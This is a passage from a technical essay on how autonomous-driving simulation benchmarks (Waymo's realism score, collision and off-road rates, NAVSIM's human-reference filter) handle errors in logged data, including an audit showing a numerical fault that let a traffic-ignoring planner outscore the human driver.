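Logged errors are unlikely to explain why SMART scores 0.78 and a much weaker model 0.72, but they could affect the ranking near the top. Ahmadi and colleagues measured a drop in score of 0.0018 after rewarding safety, which is almost as large as the gap between first and sixth place. A model could also make up that gap if, in about 2% of scenes, one of its rollouts had the same car leave the road as in the log. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 6% of scenes contain a false event. Nobody has shown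 that any leading entry gained its place this way, but the published scores are not enough to rule it out.

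## What collision rates, off-road rates and other realism measures show instead

False events in the log can affect a model's grade only if the grade depends on the logged future. Two common measures, the collision rate (the share of simulated agents that hit something) and the off-road rate (the share that leave the mapped road), do not depend on it. Of the 13 earlier ways of evaluating simulated traffic that Montali and colleagues list, ten include a collision rate.

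### How researchers count

Suppose one scene has two agents, one of which leaves the road, and another scene has ten agents that all stay on it. Across both scenes, one agent in twelve leaves the road, or 8.3%. Averaging the two scenes' rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates averaged over scenes and over agents, for agents that learned to drive among copies of themselves. In the training scenes, the average over scenes was 0.38% for collisions and 0.26% for road departures. Over all agents, the rates were 0.26% and 0.35%, so which failure was more common depended on the averaging method. An earlier version of the paper also reports that about 9% of the test scenes had at least one agent that collided, left the road or failed to reach its destination.

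Researchers also disagree on how much overlap makes a collision. Waymo counts any overlap. Suo and colleagues count a collision between boxes $A$ and $B$ only if

$$\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)} > 0.1.$$

They added this threshold because their labelled boxes were slightly larger than the vehicles and sometimes overlapped in real recordings. If two cars, each 2 metres wide and 4.8 metres long, drive side by side, their boxes must overlap by 36 cm to reach the threshold. The rule removes most false collisions caused by loose boxes. But if one car runs into the back of the other, the overlap must be 87 cm, so the rule also misses gentle rear-end crashes. It would miss every collision between a car and a pedestrian, even if the car drove over the person, because a pedestrian's box is less than a tenth the size of a car's.

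Collision rates are also harder to interpret when some agents' boxes overlap at the start. Two parked cars with this fault collide in every rollout, whatever the model does. If agents with overlapping boxes make up 2% of all agents, a model that cuts its collision rate from 4% to 3% has removed half of the collisions it could have avoided. A researcher can leave these agents out, or count only contacts that begin during the simulation. Suo and colleagues similarly ignore agents that start outside the mapped lanes when they count traffic violations.

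Published collision or off-road rates are comparable only if the researchers used the same rules, and preferably the same code. In December 2023, Waymo made its collision and off-road checks more accurate, and most entries' scores on these features rose even though their rollouts had not changed.

### What the rates still get wrong

In the kerb scene, the off-road rate correctly ranks the safer model above the imitation model, because repeating the log's false departure from the road does not improve the imitation model's score.

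However, collision and off-road rates still depend on the accuracy of the bounding boxes and the map. If two parked vehicles' boxes each extend 20 cm too far into the lane between them, a simulated car can pass through with 15 cm to spare on each side and still count as colliding with both. If the map omits a car park, an agent that turns into it counts as leaving the road, even if a real driver would make the same turn.

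The most realistic collision or off-road rate is sometimes above zero. Jiang and colleagues' exact copy of the log has an off-road rate of 11.1%. A model with an off-road rate of 2% on the same map may be driving more carefully than people do, or it may never turn into car parks. Researchers could use the log's own rates as the target, but false events in the log would then affect the score again, although only through their total.

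Suo and colleagues found a rule-breaking rate that was too low to be realistic. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula, left the drivable area or ran a red light at a rate of 0.25%, compared with 1.26% for the real drivers. They were also the least like those drivers. Even the closest of 15 simulations was 3.03 metres from the log on average, compared with 0.57 metres for Suo and colleagues' learned model. The learned model broke the rules more often than people did, at a rate of 2.77%.

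### Agents that stand still

Montali and colleagues reject the collision rate as a measure of realism because a policy of never moving, an extreme case of caution, can reduce it to zero. This works best if every agent is static, since a moving car can still hit a stationary one.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe how agents can learn this behaviour by accident when they get a penalty for each collision or road departure and then carry on driving. Early in training they move at random, so they hit a road edge far more often than they reach their destination. Training then makes them less likely to accelerate, and they may end up not moving. The remedy is to make sure they explore enough to reach some destinations early on.

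A success rate, the share of cars that reach a given destination in time, captures failures that collision and off-road rates miss. In one experiment in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a model trained on driving in Boston controlled cars in Singapore, and 57.7% of them failed to reach their destinations. In about a third of these failures, or 20.5% of all cases, the car ran out of time without colliding or leaving the road.

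Calculating a success rate requires a destination, but nobody can observe where a recorded driver was going, so researchers usually use the last position in the log. A bounding box error of a few centimetres makes no difference there, but if the tracker mixed up two cars, the destination may be on the wrong street.

### Self-play agents with very low rates

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that a sim agent should above all be reliable, meaning it does what its designer intended. They trained agents on 10,000 Waymo scenes with Proximal Policy Optimization, rewarding each agent for reaching its destination and penalizing it each time it collided or left the road. Training took a day on one graphics processor.

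In 10,000 scenes that the agents had not seen, an average of 0.44% of agents per scene collided and 0.31% left the road, while 99.8% reached their destinations. The paper reports a collision rate of about 4% and an off-road rate of 1–2% for the leading entries in the 2024 Waymo challenge.

The comparison is unfair, mainly because each self-play agent was given the endpoint of its logged path as a destination. This endpoint indicates whether the car will turn or go straight, which a challenge entrant has to predict, and a real driver is known to have reached it within nine seconds. In the earlier version of the paper, agents disappeared once they came within two metres of the destination, so they could no longer hit anything or get in the way. The simulation also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

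Many of the agents hardly had to move. When Cornelisse and colleagues counted only agents that had more than two metres to travel, the collision rate in the training scenes rose from 0.38% to 0.5% and the off-road rate from 0.26% to 0.6%.

The figures for the challenge entries are also uncertain. The earlier version of the paper put their collision rates at 5–6% and their off-road rates at 6–12%. The revised off-road rates of 1–2% are surprisingly low for models that imitate a log in which 11.1% of road users leave the road, so the revised figures probably come from a different way of counting. Self-play seems to reduce collisions a great deal, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

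The agents' own off-road rate may also help explain why cars leave the road in the log. If real drivers often turned into unmapped car parks, many logged endpoints would lie beyond the road edge, and agents would have to leave the road to reach them. Yet nearly all agents reached their endpoints and almost none left the road. Perhaps most logged departures are brief, as happens with jitter or a clipped kerb. The simulator may also apply a more lenient off-road test than Waymo does, or leave out some of the cars that went off-road in the log.

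Cornelisse and colleagues also calculated the Waymo score for 100 unseen scenes, again with the endpoints as destinations, and compared their agents with VBD, a 2024 challenge entry:

| Likelihood | Self-play agents | VBD | Copy of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.970 | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| Road departure | 0.910 | 0.879 | 1.000 |
| Time to collision | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.883 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.073 | 0.368 | 0.476 |
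| Distance to road edge | 0.262 | 0.651 | 0.715 |
| Linear speed | 0.170 | 0.359 | 0.476 |
| **Realism score** | **0.629** | **0.720** | |

The self-play agents had lower collision and off-road rates than VBD. Their realism score was low because they drove at the wrong speeds and kept the wrong distances from other cars and the road edge, not because they were safer. Ranking by collision and off-road rates alone would put them well ahead of VBD without revealing these errors.

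*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* found a similar pattern. With self-play alone, about 99% of cars reached their destinations, and the realism score was 0.65 to 0.70. Starting from an imitation model and penalising departures from it raised the score to about 0.76 but slightly lowered the success rate.

### Distance from the log

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between an agent's simulated position $p_t$ and its logged position at the same step:

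$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-p_t^{\log}\rVert.$$

Small logged errors barely affect average displacement error. If a box jumps 20 cm towards a kerb for five of 80 steps, the average changes by at most 1.25 cm, while 2023 challenge entries typically had errors of two to five metres. The same jump can cause a vehicle to be wrongly counted as leaving the road. Only large tracking failures change the average much, such as a false 30-metre jump lasting one second, which can add 3.75 metres.

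Frozen agents do badly on this measure. If the real car drove at 10 metres per second for eight seconds, an agent that stayed still would be about 40 metres away on average. But an agent that turned left where the real driver turned right might be just as far away, even if both turns were normal. Researchers therefore often score only the rollout closest to the log, so that a model isn't penalised for covering several possibilities.

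Montali and colleagues found that entries with a smaller error in the closest rollout tended to have higher realism scores, but they found no such trend for the average error. MTR+++ had the smallest average error, 2.1 metres, and came third among the submissions, while the winner had an average error of 3.9 metres.

Displacement error is a poor measure of safety, because avoiding a crash often takes only a small change of path. Suo and colleagues adjusted their agents' plans during the simulation to avoid collisions, which cut the collision rate from 0.50% to 0.12%. The average distance from the log at the final step stayed at 1.75 metres, and the distance for the closest simulation stayed at 1.13 metres.

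### Comparing whole datasets

Another approach is to pool a quantity such as speed over all scenes and compare its simulated distribution with the logged one. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. For a single quantity, it is

$$W=\int \left|F_{\text{sim}}(x)-F_{\text{log}}(x)\right|dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of values below $x$.

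False collisions have almost no effect on the Wasserstein distance for the gap between road users. Suppose 4% of trajectories contain a false overlap because a bounding box is 20 cm out of place for two of 80 steps. Correcting all of these errors would change the Wasserstein distance by at most $0.2\times0.04\times 2/80 = 0.0002$ metres.

However, pooling removes the link between a behaviour and its situation. If a model made some cars stop at green lights and an equal number drive through red ones, its distribution of speeds could still match the log. Montali and colleagues compared speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) over whole datasets and found these comparisons not very sensitive. Such comparisons would reveal frozen agents or a model that drove too slowly everywhere, but might not reveal a model that was too timid at one kind of junction.

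If researchers pool collisions instead of speeds, the false collisions in the log affect the score again. To score well, the model has to produce collisions as often as they appear in the log, though they can happen in any scene.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car six metres behind another and two metres per second faster has a time to collision of three seconds. Researchers can use this measure without the log, for instance by counting how often it falls below a set limit. Near misses then count against the model too.

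Errors in box size have a modest effect on time to collision. If oversized boxes shorten the six-metre gap by half a metre, the time falls from 3 to 2.75 seconds. Jitter can cause larger errors because it creates false speeds. If a waiting car's box moves forward 10 cm in a tenth of a second, the car appears to be travelling at one metre per second. If the car ahead is two metres away, the calculated time to collision is two seconds, although neither car has moved. Smoothing the tracks removes some of these errors.

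The measure does not cover crashes between cars on crossing paths, and frozen agents get a perfect result. Waymo's version compares the simulated values with the log, but it separates good models from bad ones only weakly. In the 2023 results, the random agent had a likelihood of 0.734 and the copy of the log 0.881. The gap is probably small because most road users are not closing in on anyone most of the time. The self-play agents almost equalled the log on this feature while keeping very different distances.

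### Diversity without the log

Suo and colleagues measure diversity as the average distance between the two most different simulations of the same scene, after discarding paths that break traffic rules. The measure doesn't use the logged future, so logged collisions cannot affect the result, but map errors can. If the map omits a car park, for example, paths that turn into it count as violations and are discarded.

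Suo and colleagues warn that a model can do well by producing varied but unrealistic traffic. In their results, the model with the highest diversity, 7.15 metres, also had the highest collision rate, 11%. It predicted each road user's path separately. Their own model had a diversity of 2.50 metres and a collision rate of 0.5%. Diversity is more useful for diagnosis, for example to check whether a model's realism score fell because its rollouts had become nearly identical.

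The table compares the measures on four tests. For time to collision, it assumes a count that does not use the log.

| Measure | Does copying a logged error help? | Does it expose frozen agents? | Does it expose unrealistic caution? | Does it reflect severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo realism score | Yes | Yes | Partly, through speeds and distances | No |
| Collision and off-road rates | No | No | No | No |
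| Success rate | No | Yes | Only if the car arrives too late | No |
| Displacement error | Very little | Yes | Partly, but it also penalises normal alternatives | No |
| Whole-dataset distance | Very little for speeds and gaps | Yes | If the caution is widespread | No |
| Time to collision | No | No | No | Partly, through near misses |
| Diversity | No | Yes | No | No |

No measure passes all four tests, so a low collision rate is convincing only alongside evidence that the agents make progress and move as people do.

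### Should simulated traffic crash?

Montali and colleagues object that a simulator without collisions lacks the rare events of real driving. They also point to a practical danger in filtering out collisions afterwards. One 2023 entry, Collision Avoidance Detour, generated complete futures and tried again whenever it predicted a collision, up to a maximum number of attempts. If a planner under test cut in front of other cars and caused a crash in 4 of 32 rollouts, a filter like this could replace all four, and the planner would appear safe.

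Cornelisse argues that in ordinary driving, collisions and road departures should be hard constraints, and that researchers should grade human-likeness separately. The essay is mainly about software that will drive a real car, which nobody wants to crash the way humans do. But Cornelisse extends the argument to sim agents, because they are engineering tools whose users need to find out why a test failed. Cornelisse and colleagues likewise argue that if, for example, one scenario in ten contains behaviour that nobody intended, engineers have to spend much of their time separating real failures of the tested software from faults in the simulator.

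I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tests in mind.

A developer who checks each new software release against ordinary traffic wants simulated agents that never cause a crash, so that any crash points to a fault in the release. A developer who wants to estimate how often the software would crash on real roads needs simulated drivers who are inattentive about as often as real ones. For a stress test, the agents should create dangerous situations on purpose, and much more often than people do.

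None of these uses requires the collisions in the Waymo log. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. At 30 km/h, a car covers 67 metres in an eight-second simulated drive, so that rate equals about one crash per 370,000 drives. The logged collision rate of 2.8% is roughly 10,000 times as high. Waymo selected busy scenes, where real drivers probably crash more often than average, but not 10,000 times more often.

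The Waymo challenge runs 32 rollouts per scene, and the realistic number of crashes in them is nearly always zero, since even one collision implies a rate of 3% for that car. A simulator that reproduced human crashes accurately would therefore look almost the same there as one that never crashed, so the dispute over rare events in real driving has little bearing on how entries should behave. The dispute matters in much larger tests, where a developer runs enough simulations for rare crashes to appear.

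Even the self-play agents crash far too often by this standard. Cornelisse and colleagues put the agents' crash rate at about one every 10 km, roughly 2,500 times the San Francisco rate. The agents could therefore become much safer before they made traffic unrealistically safe.

False overlaps between badly placed bounding boxes are a problem partly because of how often they occur, but also because a planner can learn to avoid them only by keeping an unnecessary distance from parked cars.

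### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo also uses a safety standard for its own vehicles that does not depend on matching a log. In 2026, Waymo and researchers at Delft University of Technology introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of how a careful and competent person responds to danger on the road. Waymo compares it to a crash-test dummy, but one that serves as a benchmark for a car's behaviour rather than its structure.

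An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimates when an unimpaired driver watching the hazard would react. ReD simulates the whole response. It predicts what other road users will do, updates those predictions as the situation develops, and selects braking, swerving or both. ReD is based on active inference, a theory that treats driving as an attempt to minimise surprise, so the model can also slow down early to avoid a conflict.

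Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its driving software avoids crashes. ReD compares the software with what a careful driver would have done, so a false collision in the recorded future does not make a collision by the software more acceptable. Errors at the start of the scene could still matter. If a misplaced bounding box puts another car half a metre too close, the software and the careful driver both face a harder problem than the real one.

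ReD is a standard for the car under test and would not by itself make traffic realistic. Montali and colleagues' objection could be made against a simulator in which everyone drove like ReD. Waymo says the framework could extend to other kinds of road-user behaviour.

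## Planner scores that excuse a failure shared with the human driver

A benchmark can also use the log without rewarding similarity to it. NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving software, grades the path chosen by a planner (the part of the software that decides where the car goes) on a fixed set of tests, such as whether the car stays on the road. If the planner fails a test that the human driver also failed in the logged scene, NAVSIM cancels the penalty.

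### How NAVSIM scores a path

NAVSIM takes its scenes from about 120 hours of nuPlan driving logs, according to *SV-WAM* (2026), a paper on a planner. In each scene, the planner receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on, and plans the next four seconds. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM version 2. It simulates a car following the planned path without replanning. Other vehicles react to the car according to the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

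The score for a scene, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveWLA*, write out with its weights, is

$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,(\text{EP}+\text{TTC})+2\,(\text{LK}+\text{HC}+\text{EC})}{16}.$$

The first four factors test for collisions that are the planner's fault (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving against traffic (DDC) and running red lights (TLC). The fraction is a weighted average of progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort scores. History comfort (HC) measures how smoothly the plan continues the car's recent motion, and extended comfort (EC) measures how well successive plans agree. Every result lies between 0 and 1, and most can only be 0 or 1. In published tables, the results are multiplied by 100.

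The first four tests multiply the rest of the score, so a car that leaves the drivable area scores zero for the scene, however well it otherwise drives. It also scores zero if it stays on the road but an error in the map makes it appear to have left.

### The human-reference filter

Cao and colleagues added the filter for this reason. Let $m_j$ be the planner's result on test $j$ and $h_j$ the logged human's result on the same test. The filtered result is

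$$\tilde m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h_j=0,\\ m_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The filter covers every test except extended comfort. Cao and colleagues give two reasons for using the filter. The human may have failed a test only because of an error in the data, or may have had a good reason to break the rule, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. They also warn that the filter could hide real failures, because human driving is not always safe.

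The official benchmark has a second stage, where the planner starts from artificial camera views near the place the human reached after four seconds. *WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that the filter applies only to the first stage because no human drove from those positions. Many papers report only first-stage scores on navtest, a set of 12,146 scenes. Cao and colleagues discourage this, but the practice continues. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.1 on navtest and 50.6 on the harder two-stage test.

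NAVSIM scores from before and after September 2025 may also not be comparable, because the developers corrected the code that month so that it recalculates the total after filtering the separate tests.

### A false road departure under the filter

Suppose the map omits the entrance to a car park, and the human driver turns into it. The log then shows the car leaving the drivable area, so the human scores zero on that test. (A badly fitted box is a less likely cause here than in the Waymo data, because the human drove the recording car, which does not have to estimate its own outline from a laser scan.)

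Three planners face this scene. One stays on the mapped road, one turns into the car park as the human driver did, and one drives onto the pavement on the other side of the street. Suppose all three get 0.9 for progress and full marks on the remaining tests, except that the third also fails lane keeping.

| Planner | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the mapped road | 0.97 | 0.97 |
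| Turns into the car park | 0 | 0.97 |
| Drives onto the pavement | 0 | 0.84 |

The first planner is not penalised for disagreeing with the log, whereas Waymo's likelihood score heavily penalised the safer model in the kerb scene for doing so. The second planner, which the filter was meant to help, gets the same score as the first.

The third planner also benefits, because the filter applies regardless of where or how far the human left the road. Driving on the pavement would reduce the planner's score to zero without the filter, but with it the planner loses only the 0.125 for lane keeping. If the human had also failed the lane-keeping test, the planner would lose nothing.

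The filter can even rank the dangerous planner above the safe one. If a stopped van blocks the road, a planner that waits behind it might get only 0.5 for progress and score 0.84 overall. A planner that drives onto the pavement to pass the van would get full marks for progress and score 0.88 overall, despite failing lane keeping.

### A numerical fault that made the human fail

In August 2026, an audit by Wei, Yu and colleagues, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a configuration of NAVSIM 2.2 in which the human driver failed first-stage scoring in nearly every scene. The configuration used an x86-64 processor with Python 3.9.23, NumPy 1.23.4, SciPy 1.13.1, OpenCV 4.9.0 and OpenBLAS 0.3.20, a library for matrix calculations. A fresh installation that followed NAVSIM's public specification reproduced the fault in all 32 scenes of a test set.

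The fault lies in a step that NAVSIM applies to both the planner's path and the human's. Before simulating a path, it discards the speeds supplied with it and estimates new ones from the positions by solving a system of linear equations with a pseudoinverse, a standard method for finding a best fit. With the software above, this method could return absurd answers. In one case that Wei and colleagues isolated, it gave the car a starting speed of −491 m/s and accelerations of up to 306,000 m/s². An accurate solution of the same equations gives about 12.5 m/s and 1 m/s².

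A simulated car with such speeds ends up kilometres from the road. The human's path did too, so the human scored zero for drivable area, direction and lane keeping, and the filter then gave every planner full marks on those tests.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect with a deliberately bad planner, Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. The filter turned the planner's failures into passes in 99.98% of scenes for drivable area, 99.98% for direction and 99.92% for lane keeping. The figures were only 2.4% for collisions and 2.6% for time to collision, because a car that drives off the map rarely hits other road users.

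A second planner also ignored traffic but followed the route. The comparison also included PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the true positions of other road users, and DiffusionDrive, which was trained on recorded driving. The table gives the scores on navtest. The last column comes from a diagnostic in which Wei and colleagues replaced the faulty step, for both planner and human, with speeds calculated directly from changes in position.

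| Planner | Faulty configuration, filter on | Faulty configuration, filter off | Diagnostic, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 0.00 | 13.3 |
| Follows the route, ignores traffic | 79.2 | | 45.1 |
| Copy of the human's path | 74.0 | 0.00 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 0.09 | 86.2 |

Ignore-All beat the human by 5.6 points in the faulty configuration (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6) but trailed the human by 75.6 points in the diagnostic (73.2 to 78.0).

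Without the filter, a developer would see a column of zeros and know at once that something had broken. The filter raised those scores to between 67 and 80, which look like ordinary results.

To separate the effects of the filter and the numerical fault, Wei and colleagues tested other changes with the filter left on, using 450 scenes from the harder test. Ignore-All had outscored the human on these scenes, 81.8 to 78.8. When they replaced only the method of solving the equations, the human outscored Ignore-All by 62.8 to 43.9 with one alternative and 66.1 to 45.7 with another. When they kept NAVSIM's scoring code but installed newer libraries, including NumPy 2.0.2 and OpenBLAS 0.3.27, the human scored 98.8 to Ignore-All's 12.5 and no longer failed any of the three tests. The numerical fault therefore caused the reversal, and its effect reached the scores through the filter.

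Wei and colleagues cannot tell how many published scores the fault affected, because papers rarely list their library versions. Some results can be checked in other ways. *DriveWLA* lists DiffusionDrive at 84.5 on navtest, with 95.9 for drivable area. The fault would have pushed the drivable-area result to nearly 100, so that score probably came from an installation without it. Wei and colleagues also rescored a planner's published output for the two-stage test. They got 41.74 with the newer libraries, which agrees with the reported 41.7, and 0.0 with the faulty configuration. The benchmark can therefore fail badly on a documented setup, but nothing in the audit suggests that the official leaderboard is wrong.

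### Filtered scores as training labels

Some planners also learn from NAVSIM's scores. GTRS-Dense, for example, chooses its path from 16,384 candidates, using a network that predicts how each would do on each test. The network's training labels came from NAVSIM's scoring code with the filter on, so if the human driver failed a test in a scene, all 16,384 candidates got a passing label for that test.

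In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (September 2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues regenerated the labels for all 103,288 training scenes without the filter and compared them with the originals. The filter had changed labels in 12,576 scenes (12.2%). In 11,237 of these, or 10.9% of all scenes, it had erased a difference between good and bad candidates that the network would otherwise have learned from.

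| Test | Scenes in which the human scored zero | Median number of candidates that failed before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 16,384 |
| Collision | 10 | 16,384 |
| Drivable area | 0 | |

The human never failed the drivable-area test in these scenes, so the filter had no false road departures to excuse. NAVSIM's designers say they removed scenes in which the human scored badly under version 1, which already included that test. However, Guo and colleagues found that some such scenes remained.

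Most of the excused failures are in lane keeping. A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside a junction. In the typical excused scene, the human driver got as far as 1.43 metres from the centre. Many of these drivers were probably changing lane or passing a parked car, so the filter worked as Cao and colleagues intended.

But the candidates that benefited mostly followed paths quite different from the human's. The median of their greatest distances from the centre was 6.09 metres, and only 9.1% stayed within half a metre to either side of the human's path. About two thirds also failed the drivable-area test. The filter did not change those labels, so training still discouraged the network from choosing many of the worst paths.

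Guo and colleagues checked for the fault from the August audit and did not find it. None of their simulated human drivers strayed more than 5.53 metres from the intended path, so the 10.9% applies to the filter when the scoring works properly. They did find another hidden dependence on the computer. On a newer type of Intel processor, the same code and data did not reproduce the full set of published labels in any of the 4,992 scenes. OpenBLAS chooses different routines for different processors, and when the researchers forced it to use the routines for the older processor, the labels matched in 4,991 scenes.

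### Training without the filter

The filtered labels left GTRS-Dense less able to judge lane keeping in scenes where the human driver had failed at it. Guo and colleagues measured how often it ranked a candidate that kept its lane above one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.71 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.72) in navtest scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, and 0.98 in comparable scenes where the human had passed.

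They then trained the released model for another 300 steps in three ways: with the published labels, with the unfiltered labels, and with the excused labels left out. They repeated each with three random seeds. The table shows how many points the unfiltered labels changed the score by, compared with the published ones, when the filter was off. The 95% intervals are in square brackets.

| Result | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
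|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, human failed a test | +2.48 [1.30, 3.76] | +3.52 [2.01, 5.11] | +3.41 [2.13, 4.69] |
| Lane keeping, other scenes | +0.66 [0.38, 0.94] | +0.28 [0.06, 0.51] | +0.62 [0.32, 0.98] |
| Extended comfort, human failed a test | −7.63 [−9.99, −5.29] | −6.37 [−8.83, −3.91] | −6.30 [−8.84, −3.78] |
| Extended comfort, other scenes | −1.89 [−2.65, −1.14] | −0.79 [−1.45, −0.15] | −2.07 [−2.72, −1.46] |
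| Total score, all scenes | −0.25 [−0.53, 0.04] | −0.21 [−0.43, 0.01] | +0.10 [−0.14, 0.36] |

Unfiltered labels made the planner keep its lane better but made its successive plans less consistent. Both changes were larger in the 1,816 scenes where the human had failed a test. The difference in total score was not distinguishable from zero. Lane keeping and extended comfort, which measures the consistency of successive plans, each make up an eighth of the weighted average, so their opposite changes barely change the average. The differences in the other seven tests, including collisions and drivable area, were not distinguishable from zero either.

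With the filter on, the total fell by 0.33 and 0.25 points for the first two seeds, with intervals just below zero, but it rose by 0.02 for the third, with an interval that includes zero. These results are too inconsistent to count as an effect.

Leaving out the excused labels had a smaller effect. The lane-keeping score rose by 0.23 to 0.31 points over all scenes, but the gain in scenes where the human driver had failed was not clearly above zero. The comfort and total scores did not change detectably.

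The training lasted only 300 steps and started from a model that had already learned from filtered labels, so a planner trained without filtered labels from the beginning might differ more. But the training was long enough to reveal a strong effect. When Guo and colleagues marked every candidate as passing lane keeping, the planner's lane-keeping result fell by 1.22 points (interval 0.87 to 1.56).

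It is also unclear whether better lane keeping is an improvement in scenes where the human had failed a test. In those scenes, the planner with unfiltered labels drove on average 5 to 8 centimetres further from the human's path than the one with published labels. If the human had moved over to pass a parked car, staying closer to the centre of the lane could be worse.

### When an excuse is safe

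The filter relies only on the fact that the human scored zero, which can have at least four causes: an error in the data, a sensible exception to the rule, bad driving, or a fault in the scoring code. Only the first two justify excusing the planner. To tell the causes apart, a benchmark needs evidence from outside the test, such as camera images or a check that the simulated human stayed near the recorded path. In the August audit, the path check would have exposed the fault immediately.

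Researchers can publish how often the filter changes the result of each test. A rate of 10% for lane keeping is plausible in city driving, but a rate of 99.98% for staying in the drivable area is implausible because it would mean that the human driver left the road in almost every scene. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting these rates with the library versions and including a planner that ignores traffic, which should rank last.

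The filter should also excuse a candidate's failure only if it is no worse than the human's. A human drifting 1.4 metres from the centre of the lane does not justify passing a candidate that drifts six metres. If the filter had excused only candidates within half a metre of the human's path, about nine in ten of the lane-keeping labels it changed would have remained failing.

The filter also counts an excused failure as a pass, which is different from leaving the test out. This makes no difference for the four tests that multiply the score, because a pass multiplies it by one, but in the weighted average a pass adds points. Suppose a planner gets 0.5 for progress and full marks for time to collision and comfort, in a scene where the human failed lane keeping. The filter gives it 13.5 out of 16, or 0.84, but if NAVSIM dropped the lane-keeping test from the average, it would get 11.5 out of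 14, or 0.82. The difference matters more in training, where a passing label trains the network to treat a path as good, although the human's failure shows only that the test may not apply.

Turning the filter off would bring back the penalties for errors in the data and for sensible exceptions. On navtest, the released GTRS-Dense model scores 86.6 without the filter and 90.0 with it. Excusing shared failures therefore raises its score by 3.4 points, far more than the 0.2 points separating the three best planners in *DriveWLA*'s comparison, which score between 89.9 and 90.1.

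## Cleaning the data and changing the score

Waymo has revised its realism score three times since 2023. It has not adopted anything like NAVSIM's human-reference filter, so a model still loses points for avoiding a logged event that never happened, although two of the revisions made such events rarer.

### Waymo's revisions from 2023 to 2025

The first revision, in December 2023, dealt with steps where the sensors had no valid measurement. Waymo's *Releases* (2023) lists a fix for a bug in how the collision and off-road checks tested for validity. The notes don't describe the bug further, but a check that treats a missing position as real can report a collision with a car that the sensors didn't measure at that step. Waymo did not rerun the 2023 competition, and its final results use the old calculation, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page.

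In March 2024, Waymo replaced rectangular boxes with capsules in the collision check. A capsule with semicircular ends, 4.8 metres long and 2 metres wide, lies up to 41 cm inside the corners of a box of the same length and width, so the check no longer flags false collisions between cars that pass corner to corner. But the capsule is as wide as the box along its sides, so the check still flags a false collision between two parked cars if their boxes extend too far into a narrow gap between them.

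The same revision improved off-road detection at overpasses, where a car on a bridge can be close to the edge of the road below. It probably did not change the off-road check to use capsules. *map_features.py*, by the programmer gzzyyxy, appears to reproduce Waymo's off-road code for another software library. That code uses the corner of the rectangular box that is furthest from the road. Any distance above zero counts as a departure, so a box one centimetre over the road edge fails.

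Wang and colleagues wrote that the organisers had begun to recognise the problem of false road departures and intended to revise the scoring for 2025. For that year, Waymo lists a new feature for traffic light violations and a filter that restricts the time-to-collision measure to vehicles. Neither change affects false collisions or false road departures. The traffic light feature adds a third yes/no comparison with a log that contains many errors, though its weight is only 0.05.

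Scores were expected to rise by 0.014 under the 2025 version, but the new weights can explain this without any repair to the data. The 0.05 weight on the traffic light feature seems to have come from distance to the road edge. SMART-R1 scores 0.98 on traffic lights. In the 2023 results of Montali and colleagues, the winner scores 0.664 on distance to the road edge and the copied log scores 0.713. Moving a weight of 0.05 from a score in that range to one of 0.98 raises the overall score by between 0.013 and 0.016.

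| Revision | Relevant change | Effect on false events |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Corrected validity checks | Probably removes some that come from missing measurements |
| March 2024 | Capsules for collisions | Removes overlaps at corners, but not along the sides |
| March 2024 | Better off-road detection at overpasses | Removes departures caused by confusing two road levels |
| 2025 | Traffic light feature, vehicle filter | None for collisions and road departures |

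Waymo's page for the current task still describes the 2025 version. A safe model still scores worse when a misplaced box crosses a kerb or the map is missing a car park.

### Scores on scenes without logged collisions

Emerge Lab instead kept the score and changed the scenes. It selected 229 scenes from the Waymo validation data whose logs contain no collisions or road departures. It then scored a copy of the log, an imitation-trained model, a self-play model and random motion. The imitation model is a small version of SMART with extra supervised training on its own rollouts.

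Emerge Lab has published two sets of results. In January 2026, Cornelisse corrected the order in which the code averages likelihoods, limited time to collision to vehicles and adopted Waymo's 2024 weights, which have no traffic light feature. Cornelisse also replaced the random agent with the one Waymo uses. The corrected figures now appear in Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive* documentation and are the ones to use. An older copy of the Emerge Lab benchmark page still shows the previous figures, along with results for 10,000 unfiltered scenes:

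| Policy | Clean scenes, corrected | Clean scenes, old code | Unfiltered scenes, old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied log | 0.8179 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
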